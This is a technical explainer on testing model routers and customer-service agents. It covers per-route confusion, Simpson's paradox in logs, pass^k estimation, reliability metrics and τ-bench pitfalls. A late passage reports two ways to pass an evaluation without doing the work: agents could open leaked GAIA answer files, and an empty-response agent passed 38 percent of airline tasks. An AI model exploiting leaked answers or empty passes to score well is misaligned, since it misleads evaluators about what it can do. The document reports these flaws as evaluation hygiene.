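| Gemini, compressed | 100.0 | 62.96 | 88.89 | 40.74 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI, minimal JSON | 100.0 | 85.65 | about 89 | about 76 | 71.9 |
| OpenAI, compressed | 100.0 | 58.49 | about 89 | 49.69 | 49.8 |
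| Llama, minimal JSON | 97.1 | 82.33 | 88.89 | about 89 | 68.8 |
| Llama, compressed | 53.4 | 22.84 | far lower | 0.00 | 12.5 |

In minimal JSON, Gemini and OpenAI differ by half a point overall, but Gemini leads by about 12 points on the dev route. They are nearly equal on chat, so OpenAI must have made up the difference on the task or doc routes. These differences cancel out in the overall score, but the gap on dev would matter to a company whose developers depend on the router.

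In compressed mode, Gemini's overall score fell 23 points. Its chat score did not drop, but its dev score fell 48 points. Llama's accuracy on dev fell from about 89 percent to zero. Anyone comparing the overall scores would have seen that something was badly wrong, but not which route was failing. If dev requests had made up a smaller share of the test, the overall scores would have fallen less and the failure would have been harder to notice.

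Accuracy does not always drop on the same route. Switching Llama to MJS cut its overall accuracy from 82.3 to 53.9 percent, but the model still did well on dev, and its accuracy on chat did not drop sharply. Most of the loss must therefore have been on task and doc, whose scores Zhou and Chan do not discuss.

They mainly conclude that no mode is best for every family. In a statistical analysis of routing accuracy, the effect of the mode depended strongly on the family, while streaming made almost no difference. They advise protecting the routes where mistakes are expensive or irreversible before comparing modes on cost.

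#### Where the failures were

Zhou and Chan report that 14,910 of the 15,552 requests (95.9 percent) completed without failure, but most of the 642 failures came from Llama in compressed mode. Each of the 12 combinations of model family and mode handled 1,296 requests. The format scores imply about 604 invalid records from Llama in compressed mode, 37 from Llama in minimal JSON and 1 from Gemini in MJS, which add up to exactly 642. Llama in compressed mode therefore produced 94 percent of the failures and failed on nearly half of its own requests.

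Completing without failure means only that the software received a readable record, not that the route was correct. Averaged over all configurations, about 69 percent of requests got the right route.

#### How many records were usable

A record has to pass on format, route and state at once, but the published scores give each separately. They still put limits on the share that pass all three. If *F*, *R* and *S* are the three scores in percent, then

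lowest possible share = max(0, *F* + *R* + *S* − 200)

highest possible share = min(*F*, *R*, *S*)

For Gemini in minimal JSON, no records fail on format, 13.89 percent fail on route and 25 percent fail on state. If no record fails on both route and state, 38.89 percent fail in total and 61.11 percent are usable. This is the lower bound that Zhou and Chan report, calculated from the pass rates as 100 + 86.11 + 75 − 200. If every record that fails on route also fails on state, only 25 percent fail and 75 percent are usable, which is the upper bound.

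These limits assume that all three scores cover the same requests, but Zhou and Chan scored state only on requests where it applied. The other requests cannot fail on state, so the minimum of 61.11 percent holds for the whole test, though the maximum may be above 75 percent. If a fifth of the requests depended on state, the usable share would be between 81.1 and 86.1 percent. The minimum may not hold for the stateful requests alone, because the router may have chosen the wrong route more often on those.

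The limits can also be too wide to help. For OpenAI in compressed mode, they are 8.3 and 49.8 percent. For Llama in that mode, the lower limit is zero, though some records may still have been usable. A team testing its own router has every record, so it can count how many pass all the checks on each route.

#### How far the results carry over

The test had only four routes, and Zhou and Chan did not measure whether customers or developers got a good answer. Some routing errors may do little harm if the handler that receives the request can still deal with it.

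The 324 requests in each configuration may also have repeated a much smaller set of prompts. This is an inference from the scores, several of which recur as simple fractions. For example, 88.89 percent is 8/9, 86.11 percent is 31/36, and many of the state scores are whole sixteenths. If the prompts were repeated, the requests are clustered items, and the half-point gap between Gemini and OpenAI is not evidence that either is better. Even the 12-point gap on dev could come from a few prompts, though they are less likely to explain the 48-point fall.

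Compressed mode changed several things at once, so the reason it did so badly is also unclear. Zhou and Chan say the small token allowance is probably not the cause, because a larger allowance made almost no difference between the two ordinary JSON modes. They suspect the compact code. But MJS, which still produced JSON, did slightly worse than compressed mode on Gemini, at 61.0 percent. Streaming can't explain that result, since turning it on or off had almost no effect. MJS used about half as many tokens as minimal JSON, so MJS and compressed mode may both have had shorter instructions that left out something the router needed. A team that sees a similar loss should test one change at a time before concluding that the format caused it.

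### Requests that do not name a tool

Large companies may have far more than four routes. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, tested routing on the catalogue of a workplace assistant from the software company Superhuman. The catalogue had 110 agents, such as Gmail and the project tracker Jira, with 584 tools in total. GPT-4o wrote 4,105 test requests. Some named the tool ("send a Gmail"), while others only described the need ("email the team about Monday's deadline"). GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then chose tools from catalogues of 10 to 110 agents.

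F1 stayed above 90 percent at every catalogue size when the request named the tool. On requests that didn't, GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 58 percent with 51 tools to 42 percent with all 584, and the other two models' scores fell by 20 and 23 points. If four in five test requests had named the tool, GPT-5.4's 16-point fall on the rest would have lowered its overall score by only about 3 points. Test writers who know the tools' names can easily produce such a test set.

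Recall fell from 55 to 37 percent and precision from 68 to 60. Part of the drop in recall may not matter to users. Gmail and Outlook can both send an email, for example, and the average number of acceptable tools per request rose from 1.6 to 3.2 as the catalogue grew. A router that picks only one of them loses recall, even if the user gets what they wanted. But that can't explain the lower precision, or why, with the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 chose no acceptable tool for 31 percent of requests.

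The most common error was sending a specific request to a general-purpose agent, such as the general assistant or web search. With the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 made this error in 19 percent of its choices, which was about half of all its wrong choices. These errors are easy to overlook in a list of scores by route, because each specialist may lose only a few requests, but in a confusion table they all appear in the general agents' columns. The retailer's general handler could also receive requests meant for specialists, and because it gives plausible answers to almost anything, customers may not complain.

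Gillespie and Perry reduced the problem by having a program first pick the 20 tools whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the request. The router then chose from that shortlist. Wrong choices of general-purpose agents fell from 19 to 4 percent, and F1 rose from 42 to 52.5. But the shortlist missed the right tools for about 9 percent of requests, and the router cannot choose a tool that is not on the list. A team that uses a shortlist should therefore score it separately from the router.

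Real requests were harder for the models. Gillespie and Perry took 1,435 requests from the assistant's live traffic, none of which named a tool, and three linguists labelled the acceptable tools for each. With the full catalogue, the models' F1 was 28 to 36 percent, 4 to 14 points lower than on the synthetic requests that named no tool. With the shortlist, it was 44 to 46 percent. Real users misspell words, write fragments and leave their meaning unclear, and GPT-4o's test requests did not reproduce this. The linguists often disagreed about which tool was best, but their labels had at least one acceptable tool in common for 94 percent of requests.

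These scores differ from the success rate that users experience because the researchers took at most 100 requests per agent, which gives popular agents less weight than they have in live traffic. The results also come from one catalogue with many overlapping tools. A retailer with four distinct routes would probably see less confusion between them.

Gillespie and Perry also tracked 731 requests whose correct tools were present at every catalogue size. GPT-5.4's F1 on these requests fell from 58.2 to 43.3 percent as the catalogue grew, and the shortlist recovered only about 3 points. Adding a route can therefore worsen performance on unchanged routes, so the retailer should rerun the whole confusion table whenever it adds one.

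## Testing a router that chooses between models

Model routers usually send a cheap, weak model the queries that look easy and send the rest to a strong, expensive one. Many score each query by how much it needs the strong model and use that model when the score passes a threshold.

Evaluators usually report two averages for a router that chooses between models: answer quality and cost. *LLMRouter* (2026), which describes a toolkit for building and testing routers, runs every router on the same queries and the same models, so any difference comes from the routing. Evaluators then vary the router's threshold to plot a curve of quality against cost.

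The curve means little without a baseline. Suppose half of a company's queries are easy and half are hard, and its two models have these accuracies:

| | Easy queries | Hard queries | All queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Strong model | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |

Choosing between the two models by flipping a coin for each query would give an accuracy of 71.25 percent. A router that sends 90 percent of the hard queries and 10 percent of the easy ones to the strong model uses that model just as often and gets 74.25 percent, so separating hard queries from easy ones adds 3 points. Anyone who compared the router only with the strong model would see that it halves the calls to that model and loses 3.25 points, but might not realise that flipping a coin also halves the calls and loses 6.25 points.

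### Routing by topic instead of difficulty

Earlier studies had found that routers could halve the calls to a strong model on MT-Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions in eight categories. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, looked at the categories separately. Their main router sent 87 of the 160 questions, roughly the expected half, to GPT-4o and the rest to Llama 3 8B. But it sent GPT-4o all 20 of the mathematics questions, 15 of the 20 on coding and only 2 of the 20 on the humanities.

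That could be good routing if the mathematics questions were harder. To find out, the researchers built a benchmark mostly of simple queries, meaning those the weak model answers as well as the strong one. It includes 1,000 school word problems, 540 easy programming exercises, arithmetic such as 15 − 62, beginners' coding tasks, translations and factual questions. It also has real user requests in 17 categories and separate sets for privacy and safety. A good router would send nearly all the simple queries to the weak model.

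Three of the five routers tested are open-source and learned from people's votes between pairs of answers. The other two are commercial products from Amazon Bedrock. The table gives the percentage of simple queries that each router sent to its strong model.

| Router | Beginners' code | Programming exercises | Sums | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix factorization (open) | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
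| BERT classifier (open) | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93.8 |
| Language-model classifier (open) | 92 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 65.3 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 79.5 |

The open routers sent nearly all simple code and mathematics queries to the strong model. The Bedrock routers did much better on code but still sent most of the simple mathematics queries to the stronger model. A router that sends 50 percent of queries to the strong model could be sending the harder half, or it could be sending everything that looks like mathematics.

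Two further tests support the second reading. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or coding keywords to queries on other topics, 98 percent of the routes changed on average. In the other test, a single threshold change cut the share of MT-Bench mathematics questions sent to the strong model from 100 percent to zero. Adjusting the threshold can therefore shift a whole topic at once without separating its easy questions from its hard ones.

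Most of the routers also sent the majority of harmful requests to the weaker model, which can refuse them less reliably. Such requests are a small part of ordinary traffic, so they need to be scored as a separate slice.

The models in this study are old (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Claude 3 and 3.5), so its percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the pattern has persisted. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), Wang, White and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings in August 2026, using 800 queries from a range of benchmarks. In most settings, the router's choice depended heavily on which benchmark a query came from. Within a benchmark, harder queries were generally no more likely, or only slightly more likely, to go to a stronger model.

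None of the routers beat a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same cost, and one was more than 10 points worse. Routing by topic only partly explains this. Many of the routers also choose among dozens of models that are poor value. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and 96 percent cheaper, so a router could gain little over a random choice between the two. Even the researchers' own router, which responds to difficulty, did no better.

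### Why the two averages reward it

A router raises average accuracy most by using the strong model where its advantage over the weak model is largest, usually on moderately hard queries. In the example above, the strong model adds 5 percentage points on easy queries and 20 on hard ones. If there were also very hard queries that the weak model got right 2 percent of the time and the strong model 6 percent, the strong model would add only 4 points on them. A router tuned for average accuracy would therefore choose easy queries over very hard ones to send to the strong model.

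Wang and colleagues found this in real results. When the strong model answered only a fifth of the queries, accuracy was 6.3 points higher if it got the second-hardest fifth than if it got the hardest. Cost distorts the choice further. A long answer costs more than a short one but counts the same toward accuracy, so a router can look very efficient by picking queries with short answers. Giving the strong model the fifth with the shortest answers came within 1.6 points of the accuracy from giving it the hardest fifth, at 1.5 percent of the price.

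One paper proposes splitting the test queries into a hard band, which at least half of a large set of models get wrong, and an easy band. The evaluator then reports how often hard queries reach the strong model, along with accuracy and cost on the easy band. Each answer is charged at its model's average price, so the router isn't rewarded for picking short answers. As the paper acknowledges, measuring how often hard queries reach the strong model assumes that users want the best model to try even when it will probably fail. A company that pays for those failures may disagree, and it can report accuracy on both bands instead.

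Routers have the most room to improve on queries that only a few models can answer. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five typically differed by about 0.2 points. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also reports that most methods perform about equally well. But the best setups in *The Routing Plateau* were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will be right. Queries that only a few models could answer made up 8.5 to 43 percent of each benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the shortfall. On one benchmark, the routers trailed the oracle by 51.5 points on these queries and 4.6 points on the others.

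An oracle also benefits from lucky guesses, so some of that shortfall cannot be recovered. Luck seems to account for only a small part of it. On the benchmark where the researchers checked, about 93 percent of the shortfall remained when they used the majority result of ten attempts per model.

A team can score how well the router rates queries separately from how well the models answer them. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) does this with AUC, here the probability that the router rates a query the small model gets right as safer than one it gets wrong. It makes sense to calculate AUC within each topic, since a router that simply rates mathematics queries as riskier than others could otherwise score well.

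Slice scores can improve the routing itself. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose among eight models for 2,919 coding tasks. The chosen models averaged 41.4 percent. Telling the router what kind of task it had barely changed the average (41.2), but adding each model's past scores on that kind of task raised it to 47.7. A lookup table of the best model for each kind of task averaged 47.5, so the slice scores accounted for nearly all of the gain. Choosing the best model for every individual task would have given 57.0.

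### Good steps and failed tasks

An agent may call a model a dozen times on one task, and a router can pick a different model each time. For *TwinRouterBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 970 of these calls, or steps, from 520 tasks. They reran the tasks with cheaper models to estimate the lowest of four price tiers that was good enough for each step. A step passes if the router picks that tier or a higher one. A trajectory, the full sequence of steps and tool calls on one task, passes only if every step passes.

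ClawRouter, which follows fixed rules, passed 80.8 percent of steps and had a trajectory score of 64.6 percent. But it failed 38 of 40 tasks on SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software.

Part of the explanation is that a task passes only if every step does. If each step had an independent 80.8 percent chance of passing, a nine-step task, the median length on SWE-bench, would pass only 15 percent of the time (0.808⁹). The errors were also concentrated in SWE-bench, where ClawRouter chose the top tier for only 7 of the 168 steps that needed it. The published counts imply that it passed about half of all SWE-bench steps and at least 96 percent of the steps in the other four groups of tasks, which were mostly short and easy. Because SWE-bench supplied only about a third of the steps, the average across all steps was still 80.8 percent.

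The trajectory score is a share of steps, not tasks. Its value of 64.6 percent matches 627 of the 970 steps, the ones in trajectories that passed completely. At least 457 of the 520 tasks, or 88 percent, must have passed. The same router can therefore score 88, 81, 65 or 5 percent, depending on whether one counts tasks, steps, steps in successful tasks, or SWE-bench tasks.

"Failed" here means that the router chose a cheaper tier than the stored label, though a cheaper model might sometimes have succeeded. Another rule-based router, UncommonRoute, failed 39 of the 40 SWE-bench tasks by this standard. When Yang and colleagues ran it live on 100 other SWE-bench tasks, it solved 73, against 74 for Claude Opus 4.6 without a router, and cost about three times as much as Opus alone. A version trained on the stored labels solved 75 for less than half the cost of Opus. The labels can help find the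 group of tasks where a router is weak and train a better one, but only live runs can show how many tasks it will fail to solve.

### When the marking changes the gain from routing

An evaluator estimates the potential gain from routing by grading the weak and strong models' answers and comparing the grades. A grader whose errors vary by subject will misstate that gain by different amounts in different subjects.

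Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 queries. For two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine), they marked the answers with both a model judge, which assessed the whole response, and an exact-match program, which compared the chosen letter with the official answer.

| Test and marking | Smallest model | Largest model | Apparent gain |
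| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, model judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU, exact match | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA, model judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA, exact match | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

A company that relied on the judge's marks would underestimate the value of the large model for general knowledge and overestimate it for medicine. These errors mostly cancel out in the average. The mean gain over the two tests is 33.3 points by the judge and 34.7 by exact match, so someone who checked only the averages would conclude that the two methods agreed.

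The share of queries that no model could solve has the same problem. By the judge's scoring, it was 17.0 percent across the study's six datasets. On MMLU, the judge's scoring gave 20.5 percent, while exact match implies about 17.9 percent. On MedQA, the judge's scoring gave 3.0 percent, while exact match implies about 16.7 percent.

Garg and Sagtani attribute the disagreement to several causes. The judge often withheld full marks from correct MMLU answers when the explanation was poor or unfinished, and the limit on response length had cut off 65 percent of the responses. On MedQA, it gave full marks to confident medical prose from the larger models even when they chose the wrong answer. The judge was also one of the four models under test, which is best avoided.

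Exact match is the better measure of whether a multiple-choice answer is right, but the researchers left out responses in which the program could find no answer letter. On MMLU, these were 12.4 percent of the smallest model's responses and 5.4 percent of the largest's. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain from 28.9 to about 31 points. Garg and Sagtani recommend reporting both kinds of marks wherever official answers exist, and setting the length limit so that it cuts off fewer than 5 percent of responses.

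Training can give routers the same problem. The researchers used the judge's marks to label each instruction-following query with the cheapest adequate model, which was the smallest model for 79.3 percent of queries. Three routers trained on these labels reached 79.3 to 79.4 percent accuracy by almost always choosing the smallest model. Replacing the information about each query with random numbers gave the same accuracy.

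### Why live logs can rank the models backwards

Suppose the company from the first example deploys its router and checks the logs after 2,000 queries, half of them easy. The router has sent 900 easy and 100 hard queries to the weak model, and 100 easy and 900 hard ones to the strong model.

| | Easy queries right | Hard queries right | All queries right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
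| Strong model | 95 of 100 (95%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

The strong model scores higher on both kinds of query but 21.5 points lower overall, because the router sends it most of the hard queries. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the total reverses within every group. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) gives the example of a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms them in each age group.

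A manager who saw only the last column might drop the strong model to save money, and accuracy would fall from 74.25 to 65 percent. Better routing makes the strong model look even worse. If the router sent every hard query to the strong model and every easy one to the weak model, the strong model would score 60 percent in the logs and the weak model 90.

One remedy is to compare the models within each difficulty level, then weight the results by each level's share of all traffic. That gives the correct figures, 65 percent for the weak model and 77.5 percent for the strong one. The difficulty labels must not depend on how these two models did. A person who sees only the query can assign them, or the team can use other models' results on the same queries. The comparison may still be unfair to the strong model if the router sends it the hardest of the hard queries.

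Random assignment avoids that. The company could take 5 percent of its traffic, send each query to either model with equal probability, and compare the models on those queries alone. Both models then get the same mix of queries, even in ways nobody thought to label. With about 200 queries per model, the company would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the 12.5-point difference, though collecting that many from a rare slice would take much longer. Random assignment is too risky for critical slices such as fraud reports. There, the strong model can answer the customer while the weak one answers the same query in the background for scoring.

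If the router already chooses partly at random and records the probabilities, the team can reuse its ordinary logs by weighting each result by one divided by the probability of that choice. In the example, the weak model had a 10 percent chance of getting any hard query, so each of its 100 hard results counts ten times. Its 900 easy results count 1.11 times each, giving it a weighted accuracy of 65 percent. This kind of correction requires every model to have some chance of receiving every query, as *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) states. A router with a fixed threshold doesn't meet this condition, because its logs contain no weak-model answers to the queries above the threshold.

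The same bias can make a new router worse if it is trained on old logs. Tsiourvas and colleagues took a benchmark in which 13 models had answered every query and kept only one model's result for each query, as a log would. When cost was ignored, a router trained without correcting for how those models had been chosen scored 66.9. A simple correction raised this to 83.3, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on all the results. In the simulated logs, every model had some chance of being chosen for every query. That may not be true of a real router's logs, so the correction may help less there.

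## Testing agents over repeated runs and along the path they take

Suppose the retailer wants an agent that can look up orders, pay refunds and cancel purchases. Its staff write 100 test tasks and run each one once, and the agent completes 80. If they ran the same tasks again, it might complete a different set of 80, because both the model's output and the customer's replies vary from run to run. A single run per task shows roughly how often the agent succeeds, but not whether it fails on the same tasks every time.

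### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both average 80 percent on 100 tasks in different ways. A steady agent completes the same 80 tasks on every run and fails the other 20, while an erratic agent has an 80 percent chance of completing any task on any run.

The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of *k* independent runs, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one of those runs.

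| Runs per task, *k* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady agent, pass^k | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic agent, pass^k | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| Steady agent, pass@k | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic agent, pass@k | 80% | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer. If eight customers bring the erratic agent the same problem, there is only a 17 percent chance that all eight get the right result.

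The steady agent's failures probably have causes that repeat. It may lack a tool, or the policy may not cover gift cards, so a developer can look for what the 20 tasks have in common. In the meantime, the retailer can send those tasks to staff. The erratic agent has no weak slice, so a developer should compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task and look for the step where they diverge. Retrying never works for the steady agent, but it often works for the erratic one, provided that something detects the failure and the first attempt hasn't already paid out money.

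### Estimating pass^k

To estimate pass^k, run each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If a task succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21 percent. Averaging over the tasks gives the agent's score. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

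Estimating pass^*k* as (*c*/*n*)^*k* gives a result that is too high on average. For example, a task that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 25 percent. With two runs, the proper estimate is 100 percent if both succeed and 0 percent otherwise, which averages 25 percent. The shortcut gives the same values except when exactly one run succeeds, where it gives 25 percent instead of 0, so it averages 37.5 percent.

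Raising the agent's overall average to the power *k* causes the opposite error, because it assumes that every task is equally hard. For the steady agent, this gives a pass^8 of 17 percent, but the true figure is 80 percent.

Because pass^k is an average over tasks, it can hide a weak slice. The retailer should calculate it separately for refunds, cancellations and fraud reports. Running the same tasks more times also doesn't make up for testing too few tasks.

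### Scores on τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark of 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, and a written policy to follow. The agent passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain any required facts, such as the refund amount.

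The best agent, which used GPT-4o, passed 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. If it had had a 61 percent chance of passing each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent. The agent was therefore a mixture of the two types, nearly always passing some tasks and performing erratically on others.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected retail and airline tasks, and notes that the newest version adds banking and voice. In the banking tasks, the agent doesn't receive the policy in advance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites published results in which leading models score about 25 percent on a single run, and the best models score about 40 percent when they receive the key documents.

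Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three more recent models four times on each retail and airline task. Subtracting pass^4 from pass@4 gives the share of mixed tasks, which the agent both passed and failed at least once.

| Model and tasks | Average success | Passed all four runs | Mixed | Failed all four runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 34% | 8% |
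| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 18% | 44% | 38% |

GPT-5 failed 21 percent of its retail runs. Tasks it failed every time account for 8 of those points, and tasks it passed on some runs and failed on others account for the other 13. It failed 40 percent of its airline runs, with 26 points from tasks it always failed and 14 from tasks with mixed results. A developer would therefore start with the retail tasks by comparing passed and failed runs of the same task, and with the airline tasks by looking for a missing rule or a wrong answer key.

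Four runs can miss an occasional failure. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs on each of 200 tasks from a later version of the benchmark. GPT-5-mini passed some runs and failed others on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next on 111 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. Screening with Qwen3-Next had reduced the set from 278 tasks to these 200, so the shares may differ for the full set.

### Accuracy and reliability

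Repeating a task under the same conditions tests only one kind of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
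| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy kept after tool faults; after changes to data formats and tool names; after rewording |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration (80 percent confidence should mean 80 percent success); discrimination (higher confidence in successes than in failures); the Brier score, which combines both |
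| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average could bury a rare disaster.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because another team had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in a model's word choice, so the agents may be less consistent at ordinary settings.

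Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, especially on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Part of that contrast comes from the scales. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy still has a reliability of 0.69, because it usually fails the same tasks each time, which counts as consistent, and because the robustness metrics compare it only with its own normal accuracy. When even a very weak agent scores near 0.7, reliability has little room to rise. Predictability has a much wider range, from 0.43 to 0.84.

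The reliability score is also an average, so it can hide a low score on one of its components. One agent has an accuracy of 50.3 percent and a reliability of 0.80, while another has 52.8 percent and 0.73. The first agent's reliability is higher because of its robustness and predictability, but its outcome consistency is only 0.55, against 0.73 for the second. A retailer that cares most about giving two customers the same answer might prefer the second agent.

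The study's original formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The final version corrected it to (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

The old scores are still informative, because they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents with scores that match this pattern. One agent had an accuracy of 78.5 percent and its five runs agreed on 13 of the 26 tasks, while another had an accuracy of 80.8 percent and its runs agreed on 17. So the first agent passed at most 13 tasks in all five runs, a pass^5 of at most 50 percent, and the second passed at least 14, a pass^5 of at least 54 percent. The gap in pass^5 could be as large as 27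 points, although the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. With so few tasks, the gap could also be due to luck.

The team also found that agents could look up the GAIA answers. Agents could open a file containing the correct answer, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and several websites hosted copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites. They also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. When a group of tasks gives the same result on every run, evaluators should check for leaked answers and broken tools before drawing conclusions about the agent.

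### Reworded requests and broken tools

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, repeats each task, varies its wording and makes its tools fail. The experiments covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping, with two runs in each condition. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures.

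The Gemini agents succeeded in 96.9 percent of runs with the original wording and in 88.1 percent when the request included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. GPT-4o did about as well but cost 82 times as much.

With no tool faults, the ReAct agent scored 87.5 percent on a single run (pass^1) and 75 percent on pass^2 in both travel and shopping. The share of tasks that failed twice is 1 − 2 × pass^1 + pass^2, which is zero here. It is also zero for support, where the scores were 91.7 and 83.3 percent, and scheduling had no failures. So whenever one run failed, the other run of the same task succeeded. These agents need the remedies for erratic failures, and a search for weak topics would probably find little.

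When tools failed, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 percent) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67 percent), a difference that chance could explain. Gupta concludes that faults do more damage than rewording, but the reported losses from each are the same, at 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. The tests used 20 tasks and older models, so the results are best treated as a demonstration of the method.

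The Princeton results show a clearer effect from wording. Rewording the tasks lowered the 15 agents' accuracy by 4 to 24 percent of its normal level, while tool faults lowered it by 5 percent or less for 12 of them. The retailer can test this cheaply by having staff write each task in several ways, as long as it counts the versions of a task as one cluster. Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can also disrupt an agent's performance.

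### An agent that does nothing

Consistent success means little if the test is too easy to pass. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench's airline tasks with an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38 percent of them, more than the GPT-4o agent's 35 percent.

Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. The correct final database is then the original one, so an agent that never reads the request and changes nothing also passes. Repeating the runs cannot expose this agent, because it passes and fails the same tasks every time. Its pass^k is 38 percent for every *k*, and its outcome consistency is a perfect 1.

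Some real agents have scored lower than the do-nothing agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, all run in the same general-purpose agent. GPT-5 scored 30 percent, o3 scored 20 and DeepSeek R1 scored 10. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 percent, or 27 tasks. If the do-nothing agent would pass 19 of the 50, Opus could have passed all 19 and only 8 of the 31 that required more than doing nothing, or as many as 27 of the 31.

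The retailer should therefore score refusals separately from tasks that require a change, and pass a refusal only if the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it refused. Running a do-nothing agent first takes a few minutes and shows how much of the benchmark needs such checks.

### A right result with missing steps

Suppose the retailer's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, check that the order qualifies, state the amount and get the customer's agreement before paying a refund. A final-state check tests only whether the database shows the right refund. If the agent skips the identity check and the customer is genuine, the database will still be correct. The customers in a test are nearly always genuine, so the agent could skip the identity check every time and still score 100 percent.

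Yao and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the original benchmark, where an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit consent and still pass. They also removed the written policy from the GPT-4o agent's instructions. Its retail score fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent, so most of its successes there needed only common sense. On the airline tasks, which have stranger rules, its score fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent.

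Evaluators can write tasks in which skipping the step changes the outcome. If an impostor asks for the refund, an agent that doesn't check identity will pay the wrong person, and the final-state check will catch the error. But writing such a task for every rule is hard, so evaluators also examine the whole trajectory.

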